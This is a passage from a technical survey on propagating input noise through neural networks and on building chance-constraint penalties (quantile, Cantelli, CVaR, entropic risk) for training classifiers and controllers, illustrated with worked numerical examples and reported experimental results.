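Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Here $x_1+x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 3.5, and $x_1-x_2$ between −1.5 and 2.5. After the ReLUs, the upper bounds are still 3.5 and 2.5, so the output can't exceed 6. This bound is valid but loose, because $x_1+x_2$ reaches 3.5 only when $x_2=1.5$, while $x_1-x_2$ reaches 2.5 only when $x_2=-0.5$. Interval propagation doesn't account for the fact that both expressions use the same $x_2$.

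A zonotope keeps that record. It writes every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the example,

$$x_1+x_2=1.5+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2,\qquad x_1-x_2=0.5+\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2.$$

Weighted sums keep this form exactly. So does a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative. If the input can have either sign, with lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$, the method encloses the bent line in a slanted band. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the slope and the half-height of the band:

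$$\lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \eta=\frac{u(1-\lambda)}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \to\ \lambda z+\eta+\eta\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, each such ReLU adds one new variable, so large networks need many. The slopes in the example are 0.875 and 0.625, and the output becomes

$$2.31+1.5\,\epsilon_1+0.25\,\epsilon_2+0.22\,\epsilon_3+0.47\,\epsilon_4.$$

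Setting every variable to 1 gives an upper bound of 4.75. The shared variable $\epsilon_2$ now largely cancels, and the remaining gap of 0.75 comes from the second ReLU. At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1.5$, that ReLU's true output is 0.5, but the top of the band is at 1.25.

Splitting the box also tightens the bounds. If the program cuts the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal pieces and bounds each separately, the interval bound falls to $4+2/k$. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

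A set bound gives only a crude limit on the failure probability. The box contains 91 percent of the inputs. If the output limit were 5, the zonotope would rule out failure for every input in the box, so the failure probability would be at most 9 percent. The true value is about 0.1 percent. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) get tighter guarantees in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*. Their method computes a probability box, which is a pair of curves that bound the output's distribution function from above and below. Both curves converge on the true function as the resolution increases.

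| Method | Result for the output | Chance of exceeding 4 | Chance of falling below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Mean 2.10, deviation 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 samples | Mean 2.10 ± 0.03 | 2.3% ± 0.5 | 2.9% ± 0.5 |
| Moment matching | Mean 2.10, deviation 0.90 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Linearised | Mean 2.00, deviation 1.00 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Intervals over the box | Between 0 and 6 | No estimate | No estimate |
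| Zonotope over the box | Between −0.13 and 4.75 | No estimate | No estimate |

### Why correlations matter more with each layer

A covariance matrix for a layer of 1,000 neurons has a million entries, so many programs keep only the 1,000 variances and treat the neurons as independent. Ignoring the covariances did no harm in the example only because the two inputs had equal variances. Suppose instead that $x_2$ is exactly 0.5 and only $x_1$ is uncertain, so both sums rise and fall together. Linearised propagation with the covariance still gives an output standard deviation of 1.0 and a failure probability of 2.3 percent. Without the covariance, the standard deviation drops to 0.71 and the failure probability to 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true value.

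The error from treating neurons as independent compounds with each layer. Suppose ten neurons carry the same noisy signal, and every later layer has ten neurons that each output the average of the previous layer. Averaging identical signals changes nothing, so the true standard deviation stays the same in every layer. A program that treats the signals as independent divides the variance by ten at each layer, so after four layers its computed standard deviation is 1 percent of the true one.

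The program can also overestimate the variance. If a neuron subtracts one copy of a signal from another, the result has zero variance, but the program adds the variances of the two copies. Underestimates are more dangerous in safety training. If the computed standard deviation is 2 percent of the true one, a limit that is really two standard deviations away appears to be a hundred away, so the computed risk is practically zero and training has nothing left to reduce.

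### Measured accuracy and cost

Petersen and colleagues measured these effects on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with four inputs and three species. They trained ten networks with four ReLU layers, added Gaussian noise to the inputs and used a million samples as the reference. The table shows the percentage overlap between each method's output distribution and the reference. The moment matching method with correlations in the table is an older version that approximates the covariances.

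| Method | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 | Noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised, with correlations | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Moment matching, with correlations | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples | 95% | 79% | 71% |
| Linearised, without correlations | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Moment matching, without correlations | 26% | 22% | 20% |

Dropping the correlations caused far larger errors than choosing the worse of the two approximations. At the lowest noise level, the methods without correlations gave standard deviations that were only 1 to 4 percent of the true values, while both methods with correlations were within 1 percent of the true values. At a noise level of 10, linearising gave roughly twice the true standard deviation, and moment matching gave about 60 to 67 percent of it.

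The table makes sampling look worse than it is for estimating a failure probability. Its sampling row uses a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples, which has nearly the right mean and covariance but, at a noise level of 1, overlaps less with the true output distribution than the linearised Gaussian does. The true output is clearly far from Gaussian. A designer who samples can count the failures directly instead of fitting a Gaussian.

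Both approximations get less accurate as the network gets deeper. At a noise level of 1, going from one ReLU layer to 24 reduced the overlap from 96 to 76 percent for linearised propagation and from 96 to 62 percent for moment matching.

Keeping the correlations is expensive in large networks. Petersen and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images on a single graphics card:

| Method | Small three-layer network | ResNet-18 |
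|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.29 s | 9.85 s |
| Linearised, without correlations | 6.31 s | 28.5 s |
| Moment matching, without correlations | 6.33 s | 30.7 s |
| Linearised, with correlations | 20.8 s | 251 s |

For ResNet-18, the full linearised method takes about 25 times as long as an ordinary pass. It needs only the Jacobian of the whole network, so it doesn't have to store a covariance matrix for each layer. Computing the Jacobian takes roughly as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. For CIFAR-10, that is about ten, one for each label. The older method, moment matching with correlations, needs a covariance matrix at every layer. Petersen and colleagues estimate that one pass with it through their network for handwritten digits would take as much computation as 12,500 ordinary passes.

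The full method takes about as long as running 25 noisy copies of each image through the network. Those 25 samples are enough to estimate the standard deviation roughly, but if the failure probability were 1 percent, they would usually include no failures. Petersen and colleagues add that sampled covariances and their gradients get worse when the data has many dimensions, as images do.

On ResNet-18 itself, dropping the correlations seemed to matter less. Across 500 test images, the predicted mix of labels under the strongest noise differed from the sampled one by 3.7 percentage points with correlations and 4.9 without. This is probably because most images keep their label under this noise, so even a poor estimate of the spread gives the right answer. But a chance constraint depends on the images close to a change of label, and an average over all images is a poor measure of the error on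 those.

### More accurate formulas

Wright and colleagues' series reduces the error in the covariances. For pairs of ReLUs with a correlation of 0.5, the older approximation was off by up to 0.116, the first term of their series by up to 0.020, and four terms by less than 0.0004. They also tested a trained network for handwritten digits, using 75,000 samples as the reference. The sampled variance of each of the ten outputs was on average within 1 percent of the calculated variance. An earlier method that replaced the network with a simpler approximation was off by 38 to 73 percent.

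The computation needed to propagate the full covariance through a layer with $n$ neurons grows with $n^3$, while running $s$ samples through it grows with $sn^2$. So for a layer of 1,000 neurons, propagating the full covariance takes very roughly as much computation as running 1,000 samples.

Thompson and McCrory (2026) and Kuang and Lin (2026) each replaced the infinite series for ReLU with closed formulas. Kuang and Lin's formulas also cover the sine and step functions, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and residual layers, which add their input to their output. *P3* (2026), a method for training robots, uses formulas for the variance of ELU, another smooth relative of ReLU.

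Kuang and Lin compared their moment-matching method with linearised propagation on 36 kinds of random network at three noise levels. Under the strongest noise, the median error of linearised propagation was about 340 times that of moment matching. They also proved that, for smooth activation functions, halving the input's standard deviation cuts the error of moment matching by a factor of about 16, compared with 4 for linearised propagation.

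This seems to contradict Petersen and colleagues, who found linearising slightly better on Iris. The results differ partly because Petersen and colleagues compared linearising with a less exact form of moment matching, and partly because the two groups used different measures. Kuang and Lin mainly measured the distance from a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance, which is exactly what moment matching is designed to produce. Petersen and colleagues measured the overlap with the true distribution. Neither measure shows how accurate the failure probability is. In the two-input example, moment matching gave the exact mean and variance but still missed a quarter of the failures.

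Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center address this problem more directly in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Along with the means and covariances, which are the first two orders of cumulants, they carry higher-order cumulants through the network. These measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The third, for example, measures lopsidedness.

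In the two-input example, one extra number closes most of the gap. Let $z$ be the distance from the mean to the limit in standard deviations, here 2.11, and let $\gamma$ be the skewness, the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, here 0.25. A standard correction to the Gaussian estimate is

$$p\approx 1-\Phi(z)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,(z^2-1)\,\phi(z).$$

It raises the estimate from 1.73 to 2.35 percent, and the true value is 2.28.

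Wu and colleagues tested their method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, its mean squared error was roughly 10 to 100 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage was largest for rare events. One test allowed enough computation for about 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695, but their method had a relative error under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times lower.

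So far this works well only for networks with random weights. The most elaborate version tested did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers. The guarantees don't cover trained weights, which have structure that random ones lack. Wu and colleagues did train a small network with their estimates, but it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent.

Training on any approximate formula carries a further danger. Kuang and Lin point out that a model can learn to compensate for a formula's errors, so good results don't prove the formula right. In their example, a weight $a$ multiplies standard Gaussian noise, so the true variance is $a^2$, but the faulty formula gives $2a$. Training toward a variance of 1 therefore gives $a=0.5$, and the true variance is 0.25. A network trained on a computed failure probability could likewise lower the computed value without lowering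 the real one. Sampling the finished network is a simple check, and it takes much less computation than sampling throughout training.

### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, split their input into pieces called tokens and represent each with a list of numbers. Their central operation, attention, computes a weighted average across the tokens, with weights that also depend on the input. An uncertain input therefore affects both the weights and the numbers being averaged, which the network multiplies together. Kuang and Lin's exact formulas don't cover this multiplication or softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1.

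The usual shortcut is to treat the attention weights as fixed. If $A$ is the matrix of weights and the values have mean $\mu_V$ and variances $\Sigma_V$, then the output has mean $A\mu_V$ and variances $(A\odot A)\,\Sigma_V$, where $A\odot A$ is the matrix of squared weights. For example, if attention gives a weight of one half to each of two image patches with variance 1, the formula gives an output variance of 0.5. But if a change in lighting shifts both patches equally, the true variance is 1.

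*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) compares this shortcut with a fuller rule that also carries uncertainty through the attention weights. The fuller rule is slower, and its variances can grow quickly with the number of layers because the uncertainties multiply. Tracking all the covariances might fix this, but they take far too much memory. In an image transformer with 196 patches and 768 numbers for each, storing the covariances within each patch takes 768 times as much memory as the values, and adding those between patches makes it about 150,000 times. *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) uses Wright and colleagues' series for the ReLU layers and linearises the softmax.

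Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) built the most complete system of this kind in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. They keep only variances and treat attention weights as fixed, but use exact formulas for the activation functions. They also add a rule for normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers to a standard spread. Noise adds to that spread, so their rule divides by the spread expected with noise:

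$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]=s^2(\mu)+\left(1-\tfrac1D\right)\bar\Sigma,$$

where $s^2$ is the squared spread, $D$ is the number of entries and $\bar\Sigma$ is their average variance. Errors still build up with depth, so the system multiplies the variances at key layers by correction factors, which it fits on held-out data.

The whole calculation takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass. Wieczorek and colleagues evaluated it by the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 0.5 percent. For a model that checks statements about pairs of photographs, the share was 14.6 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for an earlier method that linearises the activation and normalisation layers. Averaging four sampled runs took longer and gave 14.0 percent, which differs from 14.6 percent by well within the margin of error.

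These tests used uncertainty in the network's weights. The same rules can carry input noise, but the experiments didn't measure how accurately they do so, and correction factors fitted to one kind of uncertainty may not suit another. Wieczorek and colleagues also left text generation for future work. Text generation has an added difficulty because a language model feeds each word it chooses back in as input, so a small change in a score can change the chosen word and everything that follows.

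## Turning the risk into a training loss

For each training input, propagation produces either an output mean and standard deviation or a batch of sampled outputs. Training needs a single number that falls as the network gets safer, so that it can add this number to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,R_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the risk penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. For a classifier, the output to limit is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score, and the limit is zero.

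The share of sampled outputs that fail is hard to use as a training penalty because it changes in jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. *Generalized Quantile Loss for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) addresses the same problem for constraints on counts by replacing plain gradient descent with a method that alternates between two kinds of step.

The failure probability has a gradient, but it is nearly zero when the output is far past the limit, which is where correction is most needed. The output of the two-input network in the previous section has a mean of 2.10, a standard deviation of 0.90 and a limit of 4. If the output is Gaussian, the failure probability rises by about 4.8 percentage points per unit increase in the mean. If the mean were 8, almost every output would fail, and the slope would be about 2,000 times smaller. Training on this probability would therefore mostly adjust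 outputs close to the limit and barely change those that almost always fail. A penalty on a quantity in the same units as the output is better, because its slope doesn't shrink as the output moves further past the limit.

### Penalties on a quantile

*Machine learning approach to chance-constrained problems* (2019) makes chance constraints suitable for stochastic gradient descent by penalising the equivalent limit on a quantile. If the output is Gaussian, the penalty is

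$$R=\max(0,\ \mu+z\sigma-\text{limit}),\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

In the example, the quantile is 3.58 at a tolerance of 5 percent, so the penalty is zero. At 1 percent, the quantile is 4.19 and the penalty is 0.19. While the penalty is positive, reducing the mean by one unit lowers it by 1, and reducing the standard deviation by one unit lowers it by $z$. A stricter tolerance means a larger $z$, which makes the penalty more sensitive to the standard deviation relative to the mean.

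The real output has a long upper tail, so its 99 percent quantile is 4.33 and needs to come down by 0.33 instead of 0.19. If training lowered every output by 0.19, the penalty would be zero, but 1.4 percent of outputs would still fail.

The error can be far larger. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train simulated robots whose total cost per run had to stay below a limit. In two of their tasks, the limit ended up about 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost. The real failure rates were 0.2 and 1.1 percent, which a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation understates by factors of about two million and thirty thousand.

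Cantelli's inequality avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. For every output $Y$ with mean $\mu$ below the limit and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\ge\text{limit})\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\text{limit}-\mu)^2}.$$

In the example the bound is 18 percent, compared with a true failure probability of 2.3 percent. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\rho$ and rearranging gives a penalty of the same form as before, with a larger factor in front of $\sigma$:

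$$R=\max\Big(0,\ \mu+\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\;\sigma-\text{limit}\Big).$$

*Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for groups of agents, builds one of its losses by passing a Cantelli constraint through a ReLU.

At a 5 percent tolerance, the factor is 4.36 and the Cantelli value is 6.02, so a network that already meets the tolerance still gets a penalty of 2.02. To remove the penalty without lowering the mean, training would have to cut the standard deviation from 0.90 to 0.44, or to 0.19 at a 1 percent tolerance.

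No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. A distribution that gives 1.89 in 95 percent of cases and 6.02 in the other 5 percent also has a mean of 2.10 and a standard deviation of 0.90. The bound holds for any distribution shape, but it relies on the mean and variance being correct. If propagation understates the variance, as it can when it drops correlations, the Cantelli value is also too low.

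### Conditional value at risk

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev turns CVaR, the average over the worst cases, into a minimisation that a program can carry out with samples:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(Y)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,Y-\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

Increasing $\alpha$ raises the first term at rate 1 and lowers the second at rate $\mathbb{P}(Y>\alpha)/\rho$. These rates are equal when $\mathbb{P}(Y>\alpha)=\rho$, so the best $\alpha$ is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of $Y$. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst fraction $\rho$ of cases exceed that quantile.

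Model B from the first section satisfies the chance constraint, but its CVaR is over the limit. One of its ten equally likely outputs is 13.0 kilowatts and the next highest is 8.8, so it exceeds the 10-kilowatt limit 10 percent of the time, which a tolerance of 10 percent allows. With $\alpha=8.8$, the formula gives a CVaR of $8.8+10\times0.1\times4.2=13.0$ kilowatts, which is 3 over the limit. Training on CVaR would reduce the one large overshoot.

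CVaR is never below the quantile, so keeping it under the limit also satisfies the chance constraint. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which designs controllers, uses CVaR for this reason and because it accounts for the size of violations. Robey and colleagues add that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. Training the weights is still a non-convex problem, but finding $\alpha$ is easy for any network. Their training algorithm alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ and the weights.

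With $N$ samples, the gradient with respect to the weights is the sum of the gradients of the outputs above $\alpha$, divided by $\rho N$. It therefore depends only on the outputs in the tail, including those that are close to the limit but haven't crossed it.

For a Gaussian, CVaR is $\mu+\sigma\phi(z)/\rho$, which is 3.96 in the example at 5 percent. This is just below the limit, so the penalty is zero, even though the true CVaR of 4.06 exceeds the limit.

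A designer who knows only the mean and covariance can penalise the largest CVaR of any distribution in the ambiguity set. For a single output, this equals the Cantelli value. In the two-valued distribution above, for example, the worst 5 percent of outputs all equal 6.02, so their average is also 6.02. Tangri and Calliess note that the equality holds in general. Kishida's version also covers quadratic functions of the uncertain input, but each evaluation requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices. This is practical for checking a small trained network, but much less practical at every training step.

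The mean and covariance are themselves estimates. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* therefore takes the worst CVaR over a ball of means and covariances around the estimated ones. For a single output, a ball of radius $r$ contains every pair whose squared errors in the mean and standard deviation sum to at most $r^2$. The worst pair adds $r/\sqrt\rho$ to the Cantelli value. At 5 percent, a radius of 0.1 raises the Cantelli value from 6.02 to 6.47.

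### Exponential risk and Couellan's penalty

Exponential risk, or entropic risk, emphasises large outputs without a sharp cut-off:

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tY}\big].$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is roughly the mean, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest output. The gradient weights each sample in proportion to $e^{tY}$. Model B's 13-kilowatt output gets 15 percent of the total weight when $t=0.1$ and 91 percent when $t=1$. Robey and colleagues report that the gradients become unstable at large $t$ in deep networks. They also object that $t$ is hard to choose because it has no clear relation to robustness.

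A Chernoff bound supplies such a relation. Whenever the output exceeds the limit, $e^{t(Y-\text{limit})}$ is greater than 1, so the average of this quantity is at least the failure probability. Requiring the average to be at most $\rho$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tY}\big]+\frac1t\log\frac1\rho\ \le\ \text{limit}.$$

Every positive $t$ gives a valid condition, so training can use the $t$ that makes the left side smallest. For a Gaussian, the smallest value is $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\rho)}$, or 4.30 in the example at 5 percent. The bound is useless if the average of $e^{tY}$ is infinite, as it is for Student's t-distribution. This problem would not cause an error during training, because the average over any batch of samples is finite.

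The table compares the values for the example, where the limit is 4. The factor is the number of standard deviations that each formula adds to the mean.

| Quantity | Factor at 5% | Value at 5% | Factor at 1% | Value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantile | 1.64 | 3.58 | 2.33 | 4.19 |
| Gaussian CVaR | 2.06 | 3.96 | 2.67 | 4.50 |
| Exponential bound for a Gaussian | 2.45 | 4.30 | 3.03 | 4.83 |
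| Cantelli, or worst-case CVaR | 4.36 | 6.02 | 9.95 | 11.05 |
| True quantile | | 3.65 | | 4.33 |
| True CVaR | | 4.06 | | 4.67 |

The Gaussian formulas all grow slowly as the tolerance $\rho$ shrinks, whereas the Cantelli factor grows roughly as $1/\sqrt\rho$. At a tolerance of one in a million, the factor is 4.8 for the Gaussian quantile and 1,000 for Cantelli, and no useful network is likely to satisfy the Cantelli constraint.

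Couellan applied the Chernoff method to the network itself. *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* bounds the probability that noise moves the output by more than a given amount, using estimates of how sharply the output varies around each training point. The resulting condition on the network serves as a penalty during training. The estimates agreed well with the observed robustness on several public datasets. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, covered only densely connected networks and used three regression datasets.

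A simple case shows how a bound of this type works. Suppose the network is nearly linear around $x$, its output has gradient $g$ with respect to the input, and each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\ge d\big)\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2\|g\|^2}\Big).$$

In the two-input network, $g=(2,0)$, $s=0.5$ and the distance $d$ to the limit is 2, so the bound is 13.5 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, training has to reduce the length of $g$ from 2 to 1.63. The penalty is therefore smaller for a network that reacts less to its inputs. The tail bound in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) has the same effect, since it tightens as the gradient and the curvature of the loss shrink.

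Couellan's earlier paper, *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019), studied a cruder penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most by which the network can amplify any change in its input. For ReLU networks, this constant is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Penalising the product lets one layer have large weights if another has small ones. For example, a chain of two neurons could have weights of 4 and 0.25, which a separate limit of 1 on every layer would forbid. In a test on Boston house prices, penalising the product gave lower errors on noisy inputs than layer-by-layer limits did, at every noise level. This is one small dataset, but the result suggests that the form of a penalty can matter as well as its strength.

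### The weight of the penalty

A fixed weight $\lambda$ sets an exchange rate between accuracy and risk. The designer, however, has a tolerance in mind, and nothing in the weight reveals which failure probability it will produce. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, recommend a multiplier that training adjusts as it goes. If $q(\theta)$ is the computed quantile, or whichever of the other quantities the designer has chosen, each step makes the update

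$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(q(\theta)-\text{limit})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight update then uses $\lambda\,(q(\theta)-\text{limit})$ as its risk term. With $\eta=0.1$ and a quantile of 4.19, the multiplier rises by 0.019 per step for as long as the violation lasts. Once the quantile drops below 4, the multiplier falls again and training can concentrate on accuracy.

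Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with the multiplier on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 brought the average to the target. Accuracy was 84 percent with the multiplier and 74 percent with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each trial is a full training run. The multiplier added about 5 percent to the training time in this task and 2 percent in a second one.

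They also give an example in which no fixed weight works. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below, say, 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$. But for any fixed weight $c \ge 0$, $\cos x+c\sin x$ has its minimum either at $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint with needless slack, or at $x=\pi/2$, which breaks it.

This argument doesn't apply to the penalties above because they are zero inside the limit, so a fixed weight on a violation only has to be large enough. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations. In the example, replacing $\sin x$ with $\max(0,\sin x-0.5)$ makes $\pi/6$ the minimum for any weight above 1.73, although gradient descent can still get stuck if it starts near $\pi/2$.

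Large weights can also interfere with the main task. In *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the main loss early in training was much higher with a fixed weight of 1 on the constraints than with no constraints, while learned multipliers kept it low. The gradients of the fixed-weight penalties probably overwhelmed those of the main task.

The multiplier fluctuates because random batches give a noisy estimate of the violation, and it can also overshoot and oscillate. Damping the updates helps but adds more settings to choose. If the multiplier never stops growing, the network probably can't meet the constraint.

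### Averages over many inputs

Training minimises the average penalty over all inputs, which can hide a very unsafe input just as an average failure probability can. Suppose the penalty uses a Gaussian quantile at 5 percent, the output standard deviation is 0.90, and the average penalty over 100 inputs is 0.02. Each input might have a penalty of 0.02, which corresponds to a failure probability of 5.2 percent. The loss would be the same if 99 inputs had no penalty and one had a penalty of 2, but that one input would fail 72 percent of the time.

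Averaging the excesses before cutting them off at zero is worse. If the 99 safe inputs each lie 0.5 below the limit, the average excess is −0.475, so the penalty is zero despite the unsafe input. A single multiplier should therefore act on the average of the cut-off penalties. Its target should be a small positive number such as 0.001, because with a target of zero the multiplier could never decrease. A separate multiplier for each training input would keep increasing the weight on inputs that stay over the limit. Neither method guarantees safety on new inputs, and as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a network can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use.

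### How the loss can mislead training

Sampled penalties fail when too few samples fall in the tail. With a tolerance of 1 percent and 20 samples per input, an average of 0.2 samples fall in the worst 1 percent, and 82 percent of batches contain none. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then returns the largest of the 20 outputs. In the two-input network, that is about 3.9 on average, which is below the limit, while the true CVaR is 4.67. The formula returns the same number for every tolerance of 5 percent or less, so one sign of this failure is that tightening the tolerance doesn't change the estimated risk. Another is that the estimate jumps when the program draws more samples.

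Tangri and Calliess worked out how the relative noise in each estimate depends on the number of samples $N$. It scales as $1/(pN)$ for a failure count, where $p$ is the failure probability, and as $1/(\rho N)$ for CVaR. For the Cantelli constraint, it depends on the share of runs that have any cost, because every such run helps estimate the mean and variance. They then trained agents on three simulated tasks with a tolerance of 2 percent. The table shows the failure probability in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets.

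| Task | Failure count | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Reaching a target among hazards | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Crossing an icy grid | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Only the Cantelli method stayed clearly within the tolerance on all three tasks, and it earned the lowest reward each time. The methods also differ in how they estimate costs, so the constraint formula may not explain all of the difference in results. On the first two tasks, every run still violated the Cantelli constraint when training ended, but the agents met the 2 percent tolerance because the bound overestimated their risk.

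A network can also lower its computed variance by ignoring its input. A heater controller that always outputs 7 kilowatts has no variance and no penalty under any of the formulas, but it doesn't control the temperature. A larger factor on $\sigma$ pushes training harder toward ignoring the input. If the heater's mean output stays at 8 kilowatts, the Cantelli penalty at 5 percent allows the power to change by only 0.46 kilowatts per degree, and at 1 percent by 0.20. Forbidding failure for every error up to three degrees would allow 0.67, so the probabilistic requirement, which was meant to be milder, is stricter than the worst-case one.

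Penalties that stop at the limit at least give training no reason to go further, whereas a penalty on the variance or the Lipschitz constant keeps rewarding further reductions. When a penalty has gone too far, the standard deviation shrinks even on inputs far from the limit, while the loss on clean examples rises. One can test for this directly by feeding the network inputs that call for different outputs, such as water at 50 and at 60 degrees, and checking whether its outputs still differ.

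If a conservative bound is outweighing accuracy in training, the penalty is positive for almost every input from the start, and the finished network's sampled failure probability is far below the tolerance. In Tangri and Calliess's tests on the icy grid over a range of tolerances, that probability settled at between a quarter and half of the tolerance. The designer can loosen the tolerance in the formula until the sampled failure probability matches the real tolerance. For example, the two-input network passes the Cantelli test at a nominal tolerance of 19 percent but fails 2.3 percent of the time. Loosening the tolerance recovers accuracy but gives up the guarantee for other distributions with the same mean and variance.

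## Training classifiers with computed output distributions

A classifier fails when a wrong label outscores the right one, so training has to keep the *margin*, the right label's score minus the highest wrong score, above zero. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups trained classifiers on a computed mean or distribution of the scores instead of on noisy copies of the images. More recent work has focused on the stricter approach of computing bounds on every score the network could produce.

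### The loss at the average output

Noise training estimates the average loss under noise from a few noisy copies of each image. When an image has thousands of pixels, a few copies cover very little of the possible noise. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, avoid the copies by penalising the loss at the average output:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)],\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

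Their program computes the average output of each first-layer neuron, after its ReLU, when the input has Gaussian noise. It then passes these averages through the rest of the network as if they were ordinary values, which amounts to treating the rest as linear. The penalty therefore requires little more computation than one extra pass per image.

For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, the loss at the average output is never higher than the average loss (Jensen's inequality). The penalty is therefore a lower bound on the average loss, and it can be far too low. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss for a margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If noise leaves the margin at 2 every time, the average loss is 0.13. If noise moves the margin to 6 half the time and to −2 the other half, the average loss is 1.06 and the network is wrong on half the draws. The penalty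 is 0.13 in both cases, because the average margin is 2 in both and the penalty doesn't depend on the variance of the scores.

The noise affects the penalty only by shifting the mean. A neuron whose weighted sum averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 outputs 0.4 on average after the ReLU, and the penalty trains the later layers to give the right label despite such shifts. In a network without ReLUs, zero-mean noise wouldn't change the average output, and the penalty would repeat the ordinary loss.

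The penalty still worked fairly well. Alfadly and colleagues trained LeNet and AlexNet, two early image classifiers, and compared the penalty with training on up to 21 noisy copies of each image. They included only networks whose accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of ordinary training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, LeNet was as robust with the penalty as with 21 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it was twice as robust as the best noise-trained network. AlexNet was more robust with the penalty than with 11 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100. Overall, they estimated that the penalty helped as much as using noisy copies to enlarge the training data 3 to 21 times.

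The comparison somewhat favours the penalty. For LeNet, they tried 63 combinations of settings for the penalty on each dataset and 20 for noise training, then reported the most robust network from each group. Some of the penalty's settings assumed noise with a standard deviation of 20 times the whole pixel range, which no real camera produces. They were therefore tuning the assumed noise level rather than using it to describe the uncertainty in the inputs.

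Their measure of robustness is also coarse. They tested each image with one noisy copy at each of 30 noise levels and counted how often the label stayed the same. This gives a good average over thousands of images, but it can't distinguish a 1 percent failure probability from a 10 percent one for a particular image. It also counts a consistently wrong label as robust, which is why they compared only networks with similar clean accuracy.

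### The probability of beating one rival

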